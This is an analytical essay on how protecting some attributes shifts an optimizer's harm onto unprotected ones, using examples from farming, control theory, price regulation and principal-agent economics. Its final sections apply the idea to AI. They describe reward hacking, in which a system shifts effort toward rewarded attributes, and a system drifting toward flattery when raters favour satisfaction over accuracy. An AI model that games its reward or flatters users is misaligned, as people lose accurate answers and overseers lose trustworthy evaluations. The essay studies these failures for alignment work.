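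Farming is a larger example. People need a roughly fixed amount of food, and farmers can produce it by farming a small area intensively or a large area gently. Balmford (2021) argues in *Concentrating vs. spreading our footprint* that these alternatives can be meaningfully compared only at the same overall production, which amounts to holding *R* constant. According to FarmingUK, the review draws on individual assessments of more than 2,500 plant, insect and vertebrate species, and most of them fare better when farming is concentrated and other land is left alone. Wildlife-friendly farming still damages most biodiversity, and it needs far more land to produce the same amount of food.

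For those species, the damage curve is steepest at the start, so protecting some land and farming the rest harder reduces the total damage. The remaining species presumably tolerate light farming but not intensive farming, which would make their curve closer to convex. A University of Cambridge article on the same line of research reports a similar pattern for tourism, where concentrating visitors in small parts of a wild area appears to reduce their effect on wildlife, though it describes the work outside farming as early evidence.

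None of this shows which curve applies to content diversity or community well-being. A community might tolerate a slow decline and then collapse, or it might lose most of what made it worthwhile at the first intrusion. To find out, designers would need to measure the harm with the optimizer taking several different amounts, because two measurements are not enough to detect a threshold between them.

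### A budget that engineers can prove

For the recommender, the resource budget is an assumption. Feedback control has a budget that follows from a theorem.

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing and corrects its errors, as cruise control does with a car's speed. Disturbances come at different frequencies. A long hill changes the car's speed slowly, while a series of short bumps changes it quickly. At each frequency ω, feedback multiplies the error by |*S*(ω)|, so a value of 0.1 cuts the error tenfold and a value of 2 doubles it. Engineers call *S* the sensitivity function, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of an attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

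Hendrik Bode, an engineer who worked on feedback amplifiers, showed that under certain conditions

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)|\, d\omega = 0.$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces error and positive where feedback amplifies it, so the two areas must cancel. Reducing error at some frequencies therefore increases it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Stein proposes calling the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

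Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, set out the conditions for the one-input, one-output case:

- The system is linear, and its behaviour doesn't change over time.
- The system is stable with the controller running.
- The combined response of system and controller, called the loop gain, has at least two more poles than zeros. In practice this means that it fades at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency.
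- The loop gain has no unstable poles, which are tendencies to run away when nothing corrects them.

If the loop gain has unstable poles, the integral equals π times the sum of their real parts. This is positive, so amplification must outweigh reduction. If there is only one more pole than there are zeros, reduction can outweigh amplification. For example, Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through a loop gain of (*s* + 1)/*s*², for which the integral is −π/2. Frazzoli's lecture notes *Bode Integral* (2011) treat the two cases separately for this reason.

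Stein argues that nearly all of the reduction and amplification has to happen within the range of frequencies where the loop can be relied on, which he calls the *available bandwidth*. The integral runs over all frequencies up to infinity, so in theory a designer could spread the amplification too thinly to matter. But Stein points out that this would require the loop to respond very precisely at very high frequencies. Physical systems don't do that, because parts bend, computers sample at a limited rate, and models stop being accurate.

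For digital controllers, which act at fixed time steps, the range of frequencies is already finite. In a companion paper with the same main title, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) show that the integral over this range is zero when the loop gain has no unstable poles and there is a delay of at least one time step around the loop. They extend the result to systems with several inputs and outputs, where it applies to the determinant of *S*, the combined scaling across all outputs. Amplification can then move between outputs as well as between frequencies.

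### What the rest of the band has to absorb

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let the usable band have width Ω, and suppose the integral over it is zero. The designer cuts error at least tenfold over a fraction *f* of the band, which contributes at most −*f*Ω ln 10. The rest of the band has width (1 − *f*)Ω and must contribute at least +*f*Ω ln 10 to balance it, so the average of ln|*S*| there is at least

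$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,\ln 10.$$

The peak can't be lower than the average, so the largest amplification on the rest of the band is at least

$$10^{\,f/(1-f)}.$$

This is about 2.2 when *f* is 1/4, 10 when it is 1/2, and 1,000 when it is 3/4. These are the lowest possible peaks, reached only when the designer spreads the amplification perfectly evenly.

Widening the good band increases the amount of amplification and shrinks the range of frequencies that must absorb it. To match the fixed-requirement model, we keep the tenfold cut over a quarter of the band and require that feedback not amplify error over some further fraction *g*. The remaining frequencies must then absorb a fixed amount, and the minimum peak becomes 10 to the power *f*/(1 − *f* − *g*). The table gives the results.

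| Further share of the band protected from amplification | Share still unprotected | Minimum peak amplification | Minimum excess amplification, averaged over the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 3.2 | 1.08 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2.25 |

The last column shows how far the amplification on the unprotected frequencies exceeds 1. The theorem fixes the total log-amplification, so it is the same in every row, but the total measured as error grows. This is because log-amplification of *x* multiplies the error by *e*ˣ, and *e*ˣ − 1 is a convex damage curve. The formula also has no floor, so amplification on the unprotected frequencies can grow without limit, although a real system would become unstable at some point.

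Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, which had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, an available bandwidth of about 40 and a need for good performance up to about 3. He found that even with the amplification spread as evenly as possible, it peaked at about 1.75. That was marginal by military standards, which called for a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, and a workable version of the design reached 35 degrees. Several teams had tried and failed to find an acceptable controller with automated design tools, and the aircraft flew only with special relief from the specification. Most of the difficulty came from the instability, since the same calculation with no unstable pole gives a peak of about 1.08.

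The problem he describes with automated tools is close to the recommender problem. The designer sets weights for where error matters, and the software reduces error there as far as it can. The amplification then builds up at high frequencies, "where it cannot be supported", and the designer may not look at those frequencies until someone switches the system on.

In a later NASA analysis, *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer (2025) rebuilt detailed models of the X-29 and agreed that 40 radians per second was a reasonable figure, but not for Stein's reasons. Stein attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers, and treated it as a hardware property that no controller could change. In one of Grauer's models, the effective bandwidth was about 25 radians per second with the basic controller,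 fell to about 16 when he included the pitch sensor and filters, and rose to about 40 when he added a further compensating element to the controller. He concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

The theorem still holds despite this, and Grauer confirmed it numerically for the same model, but the width of the usable band for the amplification changes. The controller can't alter the total that the band must absorb, apart from a small error at the edges, but a better controller can widen the band and so lower the peak. In the simpler model's terms, *R* is fixed and the designer partly controls *n*.

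## When the optimizer takes less as taking becomes harder

An optimizer with a fixed quota keeps taking until it meets the quota, even as each further unit becomes harder to take. Other optimizers take less as taking becomes harder, like the recommender that loses users as well-being falls. When designers protect an attribute, this kind of optimizer makes up only part of its loss by taking more from the other attributes.

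### A gain that flattens and a cost that climbs

Suppose the optimizer gains *aX* − *bX*²/2 from taking a total of *X*. The next unit is then worth *a* − *bX*, so the first unit is worth *a*, and *b* sets how quickly later units lose value. Taking *x* from a single attribute reduces the optimizer's gain by *cx*²/2, for example through lost clicks, so the next unit from that attribute reduces it by *cx*. The damage curve still describes the harm to people, which is separate from the optimizer's loss. The formulas and figures for this model are calculated directly from these assumptions, not taken from a published source.

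With *n* unprotected attributes, and ignoring floors, the optimizer maximizes

$$aX - \frac{b}{2}X^2 - \frac{c}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2.$$

It stops taking from attribute *i* when the next unit is worth exactly what it costs, which means *a* − *bX* = *cx*ᵢ. The left side is the same for every attribute, so the optimizer takes the same amount *x* from each. The even split, which was an assumption in the fixed-requirement model, is a consequence of rising costs here. Substituting *X* = *nx* gives

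$$x = \frac{a}{c+bn}, \qquad X = \frac{na}{c+bn}.$$

The table uses *a* = 12, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3. The optimizer would take at most *a*/*b* = 12 units even if taking them required no effort, which matches the quota in the earlier example.

| Unprotected attributes, *n* | Taken from each | Total taken | Total harm if *d* = *x*² | Displacement share of the next constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 0.79 |
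| 6 | 1.33 | 8 | 10.7 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Protecting eleven of the twelve attributes nearly quadruples the loss to the remaining one, from 0.8 to 3. Under the quota, the same eleven constraints multiplied that loss by twelve. The total taken falls by more than two thirds, whereas under the quota it stayed at 12. If harm is proportional to the amount taken, every constraint in this table reduces total harm.

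### How much moves to the other attributes

With six unprotected attributes, the optimizer takes 1.33 units from each, or 8 in total, and the next unit is worth 4 and costs 4. If the designers protected one attribute and the optimizer changed nothing else, it would have only 6.67 units, and the next unit would be worth 5.33 but still cost 4. So the optimizer takes more from the other five, which lowers the value of the next unit and raises its cost until both reach 4.5. It is then taking 1.5 units from each. Together, the five attributes lose a further 0.83 units, which is 62.5% of the 1.33 that the protected attribute used to supply.

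The same calculation for any *n* gives the displacement share:

$$\frac{(n-1)\,(x_{n-1} - x_n)}{x_n} = \frac{b(n-1)}{c + b(n-1)},$$

where $x_n$ is the amount taken from each of *n* unprotected attributes.

Displacement depends on *b*, because the attributes affect one another only through the total. If *b* = 0, a unit is worth *a* however many the optimizer already has. The optimizer then takes *a*/*c* from each attribute regardless of how many are open to it, and the displacement share is zero. As *b* grows very large with *a*/*b* fixed at *R*, the optimizer behaves as it would under a fixed requirement. The amount taken from each attribute approaches *R*/*n*, and the share approaches 1 as long as other attributes remain. For example, with *a* = 1,200, *b* = 100 and *c* = 3, the optimizer takes 3.96 from each of three attributes or 11.65 from a single one, close to the 4 and 12 it would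 take under a fixed requirement.

The displaced share also rises with the number of attributes left unprotected, so it can be close to 100% even when *b* is small. With *b* = 0.1, *c* = 3 and 301 unprotected attributes, protecting one displaces 91% of what it was supplying onto the other 300, but each of those loses only about an extra 0.3% of that amount. A designer watching those attributes would probably see no change in any of them.

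Attributes usually differ in how much they cost the optimizer to draw on. Let attribute *i* have its own cost $c_i$, and let *K* be the sum of $1/c_i$ over the attributes that are still unprotected after the new constraint. The displacement share becomes

$$\frac{bK}{1+bK}.$$

How hard the newly protected attribute was to draw on doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects how much the optimizer was taking from that attribute but not what fraction of that amount moves. The displaced amount is divided among the other attributes in proportion to $1/c_i$, where $c_i$ is how hard attribute $i$ is to draw on, so an attribute that is a third as hard to draw on as another absorbs three times as much. This could harm community well-being. Users probably notice a repetitive feed quickly and leave, but they may take months to connect the app with feeling worse, so lowering well-being may be easier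 for the recommender than lowering diversity.

With equal costs, one observed share is enough to estimate the ratio of the two parameters. If protecting one of *n* attributes displaces a fraction *s*, then

$$\frac{c}{b} = \frac{(n-1)(1-s)}{s}.$$

With two unprotected attributes and rising costs, the recommender's displacement share was 3/8, which gives a ratio of 5/3. This estimate depends on the assumption that value and cost change at constant rates, so a second measurement after adding another constraint would be a useful check.

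### When one more constraint raises the total

The harm column in the table rises and then falls. With *d* = *x*², total harm is

$$\frac{na^2}{(c+bn)^2}.$$

If *n* could vary continuously, total harm would peak at *n* = *c*/*b*, which is 3 here. For whole numbers, protecting one of *n* attributes raises total harm exactly when *n*(*n* − 1) is greater than (*c*/*b*)². Going from four unprotected attributes to three raises it slightly, from 11.8 to 12, and going from three to two lowers it to 11.5. Total harm therefore rises with the early constraints and falls with the late ones. In this example, it is still 9 with eleven attributes protected, compared with 7.7 with no protection, and only the twelfth constraint brings it below that starting value.

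A more general rule doesn't depend on why the optimizer stops. Suppose it takes *x* from each of *n* attributes and the designers protect one, with displacement share *s* spread evenly over the others. The protected attribute's harm of *x*² disappears. Each of the others now loses *x* + *sx*/(*n* − 1), which adds 2*sx*² + *s*²*x*²/(*n* − 1) in total. Total harm therefore rises when

$$2s + \frac{s^2}{n-1} > 1.$$

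The break-even share is slightly below one half and approaches one half as *n* grows. Steeper damage curves lower it. For *d* = *xᵖ* with *p* greater than 1, a share of 1/*p* or more is enough to raise total damage, so if damage grows with the cube of the amount taken, a share of one third is enough. If damage grows linearly, any share below 1 lowers the total.

The result is less favourable for designers who care most about the worst-hit attribute, because the damage to it, *a*/(*c* + *bn*), rises with every constraint until the last. That damage can't exceed *a*/(*c* + *b*), whereas under a quota with no floors it can reach the whole of *R*.

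### Why a smaller total response doesn't protect each attribute

In economics, the Le Chatelier principle says that an optimizer responds less to a change when one of its choices is held fixed. It is named after the French scientist who stated a loose version for physical systems in equilibrium. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (Samuelson, 1970) illustrates it with a balloon. Squeezing an insulated balloon, which can't lose heat, reduces its volume less than squeezing one that can return to room temperature. Similarly, a firm that uses labour and land hires less labour when wages rise, but it cuts back less if it can't change the amount of land.

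The result holds whether the two inputs are substitutes or complements. If organic fertilizer becomes more expensive, a farm can switch to inorganic fertilizer, but if its supply of inorganic fertilizer is fixed, it cuts back less on organic. Pumps and insecticides work together, so if pumps become more expensive, a farm buys fewer pumps and less insecticide. Having less insecticide makes the remaining pumps less useful, so the farm cuts pumps further. Fixing the amount of insecticide prevents that further cut. In both cases, the constraint reduces the farm's response to the price. Samuelson (1960), in *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle*, had earlier turned the vague physical principle into a theorem about the matrices that arise in maximization problems, and used it to show how rationing makes demand less sensitive to price.

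In the rising-cost model, *a* acts as the price and *X* as the quantity. When *a* rises by 1, the total taken rises by *n*/(*c* + *bn*). This is 0.8 with twelve unprotected attributes and 0.25 with one, so each constraint makes the total less responsive, as the principle requires. But the amount taken from each unprotected attribute rises by 1/(*c* + *bn*), which increases from 0.07 with twelve unprotected attributes to 0.25 with one. The principle applies to the quantity whose own price has changed, which here is the total, so it doesn't limit how the optimizer divides that total among the attributes.

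Samuelson's version applies to small changes, and it can fail for large ones if two inputs switch between being substitutes and complements along the way. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *The LeChatelier Principle*, extended it to large price changes and a much wider range of maximization problems. They assumed that some choices can't change in the short run and the rest can change freely, as with protected and unprotected attributes. Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2022), in *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle*, allowed almost any adjustment cost, provided that moving a choice back towards its starting value never raises that cost.

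Their theorem shows that, under its conditions, there is an optimal response with adjustment costs in which each choice lies between its starting value and the value it would reach without those costs. If this guarantee applied here, protecting diversity couldn't increase the harm to well-being. But the theorem requires the choices to be complements, so that taking more from one attribute never makes taking from another less attractive. When *b* is positive they are substitutes, because each unit the optimizer gets from diversity reduces its gain from the next unit of well-being.

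Dekel and colleagues cover one case with substitutes. When there are only two choices, reversing the sign of one turns the substitutes into complements. This works for a change that favours one choice over the other, such as a fall in wages that leads a firm to replace machines with workers. A rise in *a* makes taking from both attributes more attractive, so reversing a sign doesn't help, even when there are only two attributes.

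Some attributes may well be complements. A feed with little variety might make it easier to keep users scrolling after they have stopped enjoying it, in which case protecting diversity would also help well-being. In the model, complements have a negative *b*, small enough in magnitude that *c* + *bn* stays positive. With *b* = −0.1, *c* = 3 and twelve unprotected attributes, the displacement share is −0.58, so protecting one attribute reduces the amount taken from the others by 58% of what the protected one was losing. Designers who know whether two attributes are substitutes or complements can therefore tell whether protecting one will harm or help the other, even before they know by how much.

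### A limit on how far the optimizer can move

Training can also restrain an optimizer by limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Developers who fine-tune a language model with a reward often penalize its distance from the original model, to keep training from sacrificing everything else for a higher score. Because the penalty applies to the overall distance rather than to each attribute separately, it can shift harm from some attributes to others.

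Suppose the reward depends on the sum of *J* attributes, and *n* others are unprotected. The total change must be zero, so whatever the rewarded attributes gain, the unprotected ones lose. The sum of all the squared changes can be at most ρ². For a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when the changes are equal, so the best plan raises each rewarded attribute by *X*/*J* and lowers each unprotected one by *X*/*n*. It uses the whole allowance, which gives

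$$\frac{X^2}{J} + \frac{X^2}{n} = \rho^2, \qquad x = \frac{X}{n} = \rho\sqrt{\frac{J}{n(J+n)}}.$$

The next table applies the formula to *J* = 4 and ρ = 6. Like the formula, its figures are calculations from the stated assumptions, not published results.

| Unprotected attributes, *n* | Loss to each | Total loss | Total harm if *d* = *x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | 10.4 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 9.3 | 14.4 |
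| 3 | 2.62 | 7.9 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 5.37 | 5.4 | 28.8 |

The total loss falls with each constraint, as it did with rising costs, but the squared harm, ρ²*J*/(*J* + *n*), has no turning point. It keeps growing until the designers protect the last attribute, then drops to zero because the optimizer has nothing left to take for the rewarded attributes. The displacement share is 0.87 for the first of twelve constraints and 0.55 when two attributes remain, so it never falls below the break-even value.

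The optimizer always moves as far as it is allowed. Losses account for a quarter of its squared movement when twelve attributes are unprotected and four fifths when only one is, with gains accounting for the rest. Protecting more attributes therefore makes the optimizer less effective at raising its reward, but a larger share of its movement goes into damage.

For language models, developers usually measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the trained model and those of the original. The link to squared distance is exact in a simple case. Suppose the attributes vary independently from one output to the next, each with a normal (Gaussian) distribution of variance σ², and training shifts only the averages, by an amount $\delta_i$ for attribute *i*. Then

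$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \delta_i^2.$$

A cap of κ on the divergence is therefore the same as setting ρ = σ√(2κ). If σ is 3, the table's allowance of 6 corresponds to a KL divergence of 2. When the variances differ, each attribute's squared change is divided by its variance, and the loss to each unprotected attribute is proportional to that variance. An attribute with twice the standard deviation of another loses four times as much. Training can most easily lower an attribute that already varies a lot between outputs, because the outputs still resemble the original model's when the attribute's average falls.

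A penalty has a different effect from a cap. If the training objective subtracts β times the divergence, the optimizer can choose to move less, and the problem turns out to be the rising-cost model with

$$a = 1, \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{\sigma^2 J}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta}{\sigma^2}.$$

The ratio *c*/*b* is then *J*, so squared harm peaks when the number of unprotected attributes equals the number of rewarded ones. If β is set so that the harm for twelve unprotected attributes is 9, as in the table, the harm is 11.5 for six, 11.8 for three and 7.7 for one, compared with 28.8 for one under the cap. Developers who keep β fixed as they add constraints would get these lower figures. If they instead reduce β each time to bring the divergence back to a target, they are applying a cap, and the harm keeps growing.

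Real outputs aren't Gaussian, and for other smooth distributions the squared-distance form approximates KL divergence only for small changes. For larger changes, the divergence doesn't always grow as a choice moves further from its starting point. Dekel and colleagues use KL divergence as the penalty for holding an optimistic belief, and give an example with three possible outcomes in which making an already optimistic belief more optimistic brings it closer to the original in KL divergence.

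### What happened when regulators capped a price

Price regulation provides real-world measurements of displacement. Here the optimizer is a firm that sets several prices. When a regulator caps one of them, the firm may raise the others to compensate. Economists call this a waterbed effect, a term control engineers also use for Bode's integral.

One example is the termination rate, the fee a mobile operator charges another network for connecting a call to one of its customers. People calling from fixed lines pay this fee indirectly but don't choose the operator of the person they call, so operators could set it very high. They spent some of the money on cheaper deals to attract customers. When regulators cut the rate, each customer was worth less to an operator, so operators had less reason to offer low prices.

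Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, compared mobile prices in more than twenty countries over six years, using differences in when and how strictly regulators stepped in. They needed this comparison because termination rates and mobile prices were both falling anyway, which could hide any displacement. They estimated that regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and raised mobile retail prices by 5% (2% to 15%, depending on the method). The price increase came to about 25 euros a year for the average subscriber.

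These percentages don't imply a displacement share of one half, because they refer to different sums of money. Profits are more informative. Operators earned less when termination rates were lower, so they must have recovered only part of the loss from their customers, which puts the share below 1. Genakos and Valletti also found more displacement where competition was intense and most people already had a phone, which fits the models. A firm in a very competitive market earns little more than it needs to stay in business, so it behaves much like an optimizer with a quota, while a firm with comfortable profits can absorb a loss.

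Vodafone, a large mobile operator, funded the research and later cited it in opposing further cuts. The same economists, Genakos and Valletti, then revisited the question in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation*, using data on 27 countries up to 2011. Their coefficients imply that a 10% cut raised customers' bills by about 8% between 2002 and early 2006. Over the whole decade, the increase is below 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They still found displacement of about 3% in countries that introduced regulation between 2003 and 2005, but none in those that started later.

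They attribute this to people having begun to call mobiles mostly from other mobiles. In the UK, calls from fixed lines to mobiles fell from 15.7 billion minutes in 2005 to 9.4 billion in 2012, while calls between different mobile networks rose from 16 billion to 43 billion. Operators both pay and receive termination rates on calls between mobile networks, so a cut also lowers their costs and can make them compete harder. Countries where mobile traffic was already high when regulation began showed no displacement, which supports this account. The displacement share can therefore change within an industry, and an estimate from one period may be badly wrong a few years later.

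Limits on credit card fees had a more encouraging result. The US CARD Act of 2009 limited several fees that banks charged cardholders, and critics predicted that banks would raise interest rates instead. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million accounts, comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. Among borrowers with low credit scores, the law reduced fees by 5.3% of the average balance a year, and the estimated offset through higher interest was about zero. They also found no reduction in credit limits, but their estimate for the number of new accounts was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change.

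Here the offset is a displacement share, since it compares extra interest with lost fees. The data rule out a share above 61% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out shares between 50% and 61%, where total harm would rise if damage grew with the square of the amount taken. For moderate sums of money, harm is probably close to proportional to the amount taken, so borrowers as a group would be better off at any share below 100%.

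Agarwal and colleagues argue that full displacement should occur if competition forces the overall price down to cost, or if customers notice every fee and respond only to the total. Banks had some market power, and many borrowers paid little attention to fees for late payment or for exceeding their credit limit. A bank could therefore lose fee income without gaining a new reason to raise interest, like an optimizer with *b* near zero. Executives at two large banks expected the law to reduce profits by hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which fits with the banks bearing the loss.

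The comparison with business cards would miss any increase that banks applied equally to both kinds of card. The data also cover only about two years after the main rules took effect, so banks could still have responded later. The result for another capped fee lies between the extremes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech that banks recovered about 30% of the revenue they lost when the US capped the fees that merchants pay on debit card purchases.

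## When protection means adding a term to the reward

Adding content diversity to the recommender's reward, instead of holding it at a fixed level, gives the optimizer an incentive to raise it, but doing so takes effort away from other attributes. Economists studied the same problem in employment, where an employer sets a worker's pay much as a designer sets an optimizer's reward. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in this area of economic theory.

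### Paying for one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a debate at the time over teacher pay, in which reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and that a fixed wage would be better.

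In the model, a teacher puts effort $t_1$ into tested skills and $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus α for each point of measured performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the teacher puts some effort into higher-order thinking for no extra pay. The effect of a higher α on that effort depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, where effort on one makes further effort on the other harder for the teacher, or complements, where it makes further effort on the other easier.

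To see the size of the effect, suppose the teacher's personal cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + c\,t_1 t_2 - m(t_1 + t_2),$$

where *m* is the enjoyment of work and *c* is the interaction between the tasks. If *c* is 0.5, raising α by 1 increases effort on tested skills by 1.33 and reduces effort on higher-order thinking by 0.67. If *c* is −0.5, tested skills gain the same 1.33 and higher-order thinking gains 0.67 as well.

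Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best α for the general case:

$$\alpha = \frac{v_1 - v_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + \eta\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the school. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly the cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The numerator is the value of an extra unit of effort on the tested skills, $t_1$, minus the value of the $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of $t_2$ it displaces. In the denominator, η is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the test. This noise makes the teacher's bonus unpredictable, so the school has to pay the teacher for bearing that risk.

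If the teacher doesn't mind risk, and if effort on either task is worth 1 to the school, the best α in the example is 1 − *c*, which is 0.5 for the substitutes and 1.5 for the complements. If effort on higher-order thinking is worth 3 instead, the best α for the substitutes is −0.5. The school would then do best to pay the teacher less when scores are higher, even though it values the tested skills.

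### When flat pay is best

Contracts for remodelling a home rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this with a contractor who will happily work 40 hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The homeowner can ask for 20 hours of careful attention to detail and 20 hours of work towards the deadline. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor will spend all 40 hours on the deadline, because each hour spent on care would reduce the bonus. If a job done without care is worth nothing to the homeowner, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

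This result holds only if the tasks are perfect substitutes, the care is essential, and a contractor with no bonus is willing to follow instructions. With weaker assumptions, the earlier formula usually gives a smaller bonus rather than none. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that commercial construction contracts often do reward timely completion, which they attribute to commercial buyers being better able than homeowners to specify and check quality. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that homeowners often change the design midway, which would void a deadline clause.

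### Removing the competition for effort

An employer can also encourage a task by making the alternatives less attractive or forbidding them. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who splits time between a paid job and private activities, such as personal phone calls. The employer can ban a private activity completely but can't limit how long the worker spends on it.

Suppose an hour on the job is worth 10 to the employer, and *t* hours of a private activity are worth 20√*t* to the worker. A worker who earns 6 for each hour on the job spends 2.8 hours on the private activity, which is worth 33 to the worker and costs the employer 28 in lost output, so allowing it is efficient. At a pay rate of 4, the worker spends 6.25 hours on it, which is worth 50 but costs 62.5, so a ban is better. The lower pay rate gives the worker less reason to stop. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain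 why bureaucracies, where performance is hard to measure, have so many rules.

If a worker is banned from one private activity and the pay rate stays the same, they spend all the freed hours on the paid job and don't change the time they spend on any other private activity. Each extra hour on the job earns the same amount, so the worker does each private activity only until another hour of it would be worth less than that. As with constraints that hold an attribute fixed, the effect on the remaining activities depends on where the freed effort can go.

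### The same model applied to AI

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt this theory to AI systems. Quality has *N* attributes, and the total value to people is the sum of each attribute's level times its true weight $w_i$. The system has an effort budget *B*, and effort $e_i$ raises attribute *i* to the level $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. Developers evaluate only *K* of the attributes and give each a reward weight $r_i$.

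The system behaves as if it cared partly about the reward and partly about what people want. The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its motivation that comes from the reward. Each attribute therefore has an effective weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if rewarded,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if unrewarded.}\end{cases}$$

Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but they don't claim that the system literally computes this sum.

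Their Proposition 1 states that each unrewarded attribute gets no more effort than it would under the best allocation, and less if every attribute gets some effort in both cases. Total value also falls short of the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of each attribute's effective weight to its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for unrewarded attributes and higher for rewarded ones, so the system moves effort towards the rewarded ones.

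The proposition holds only if at least one attribute is rewarded, although Wang and Huang don't state this condition. If *K* is zero, every ratio is 1 − λ and the system divides its effort as people would want. This case resembles the contractor on a flat fee and requires an equally demanding assumption, that the system spends its whole budget without any reward.

Wang and Huang call the ratio $\tilde w_i/w_i$ the *distortion index*. They suggest calculating it before deployment, with $r_i$ taken from the reward model's gradient and $w_i$ from expert judgement or user studies. For example, human raters may struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but incorrect one. User satisfaction would then have a higher index than accuracy, and the system would tend towards flattery.

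Whether an attribute gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The paper's claim that a rewarded attribute gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1 can therefore be wrong. For example, with ten attributes of true weight 1, $g(e) = \sqrt{e}$, a budget of 10 and λ = 0.5, rewarding a single attribute at half its true weight gives it an index of 0.75. It still gets 2 units of effort, twice the ideal amount, because the other nine have an index of only 0.5. The index also can't rank the unrewarded attributes by risk, since it is 1 − λ for all of them.

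### What one more reward term does

At the system's chosen allocation, a little more effort is worth the same wherever it goes:

$$\tilde w_i\, g_i'(e_i) = \mu,$$

where μ acts as the price of effort. Adding a reward for one more attribute makes effort on it more valuable to the system. At the old price, the system would want to use more effort than it has, so the price must rise. The effective weights of the other attributes haven't changed, and with diminishing returns a higher price means less effort on each of them. Every attribute that is still unrewarded therefore gets less, and so do the attributes that already had a reward.

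The next table continues the ten-attribute example, with each rewarded attribute now at its true weight of 1. The figures are calculated from Wang and Huang's equations and don't appear in their preprint. Total harm counts only how far the unrewarded attributes fall below 1, their level when effort is evenly divided. Total value also includes gains on the rewarded attributes.

| Rewarded attributes, *K* | Effort on each rewarded attribute | Effort on each unrewarded attribute | Total harm | Total value |
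|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none rewarded | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.1 | 9.65 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 9.43 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.8 | 9.49 |
| 9 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 9.88 |
| 10 | 1 | none left | 0 | 10 |

As terms are added to the reward, the shortfall in total value rises from zero to 0.57 and then falls back to zero. The first term creates an imbalance by pulling effort towards a single attribute. Later terms pull effort away from attributes that have too much of it as well as from those that have too little, and eventually the improvement in balance outweighs the damage.

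Effort on each unrewarded attribute keeps falling as reward terms are added. When nine attributes are rewarded, total value is within about 1% of the best possible, but the tenth attribute gets just over a quarter of its ideal effort, and its level has dropped from 1 to 0.52. A developer who tracked only total value would see steady improvement from the fourth reward term onwards, while the unrewarded attributes kept getting worse.

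### Whether more tools make the loss larger

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one attribute, such as whether the system uses it correctly. A fixed fraction of tool pairs each add another, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. The number of attributes therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. Evaluating each attribute takes at least some minimum amount of resources, so the share of attributes that developers can evaluate falls towards zero unless their evaluation budget grows just as fast.

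The coverage argument follows from these assumptions. For example, if every pair of tools interacts and developers can evaluate only three attributes per tool, they cover at most 55% of the attributes with ten tools and 6% with a hundred.

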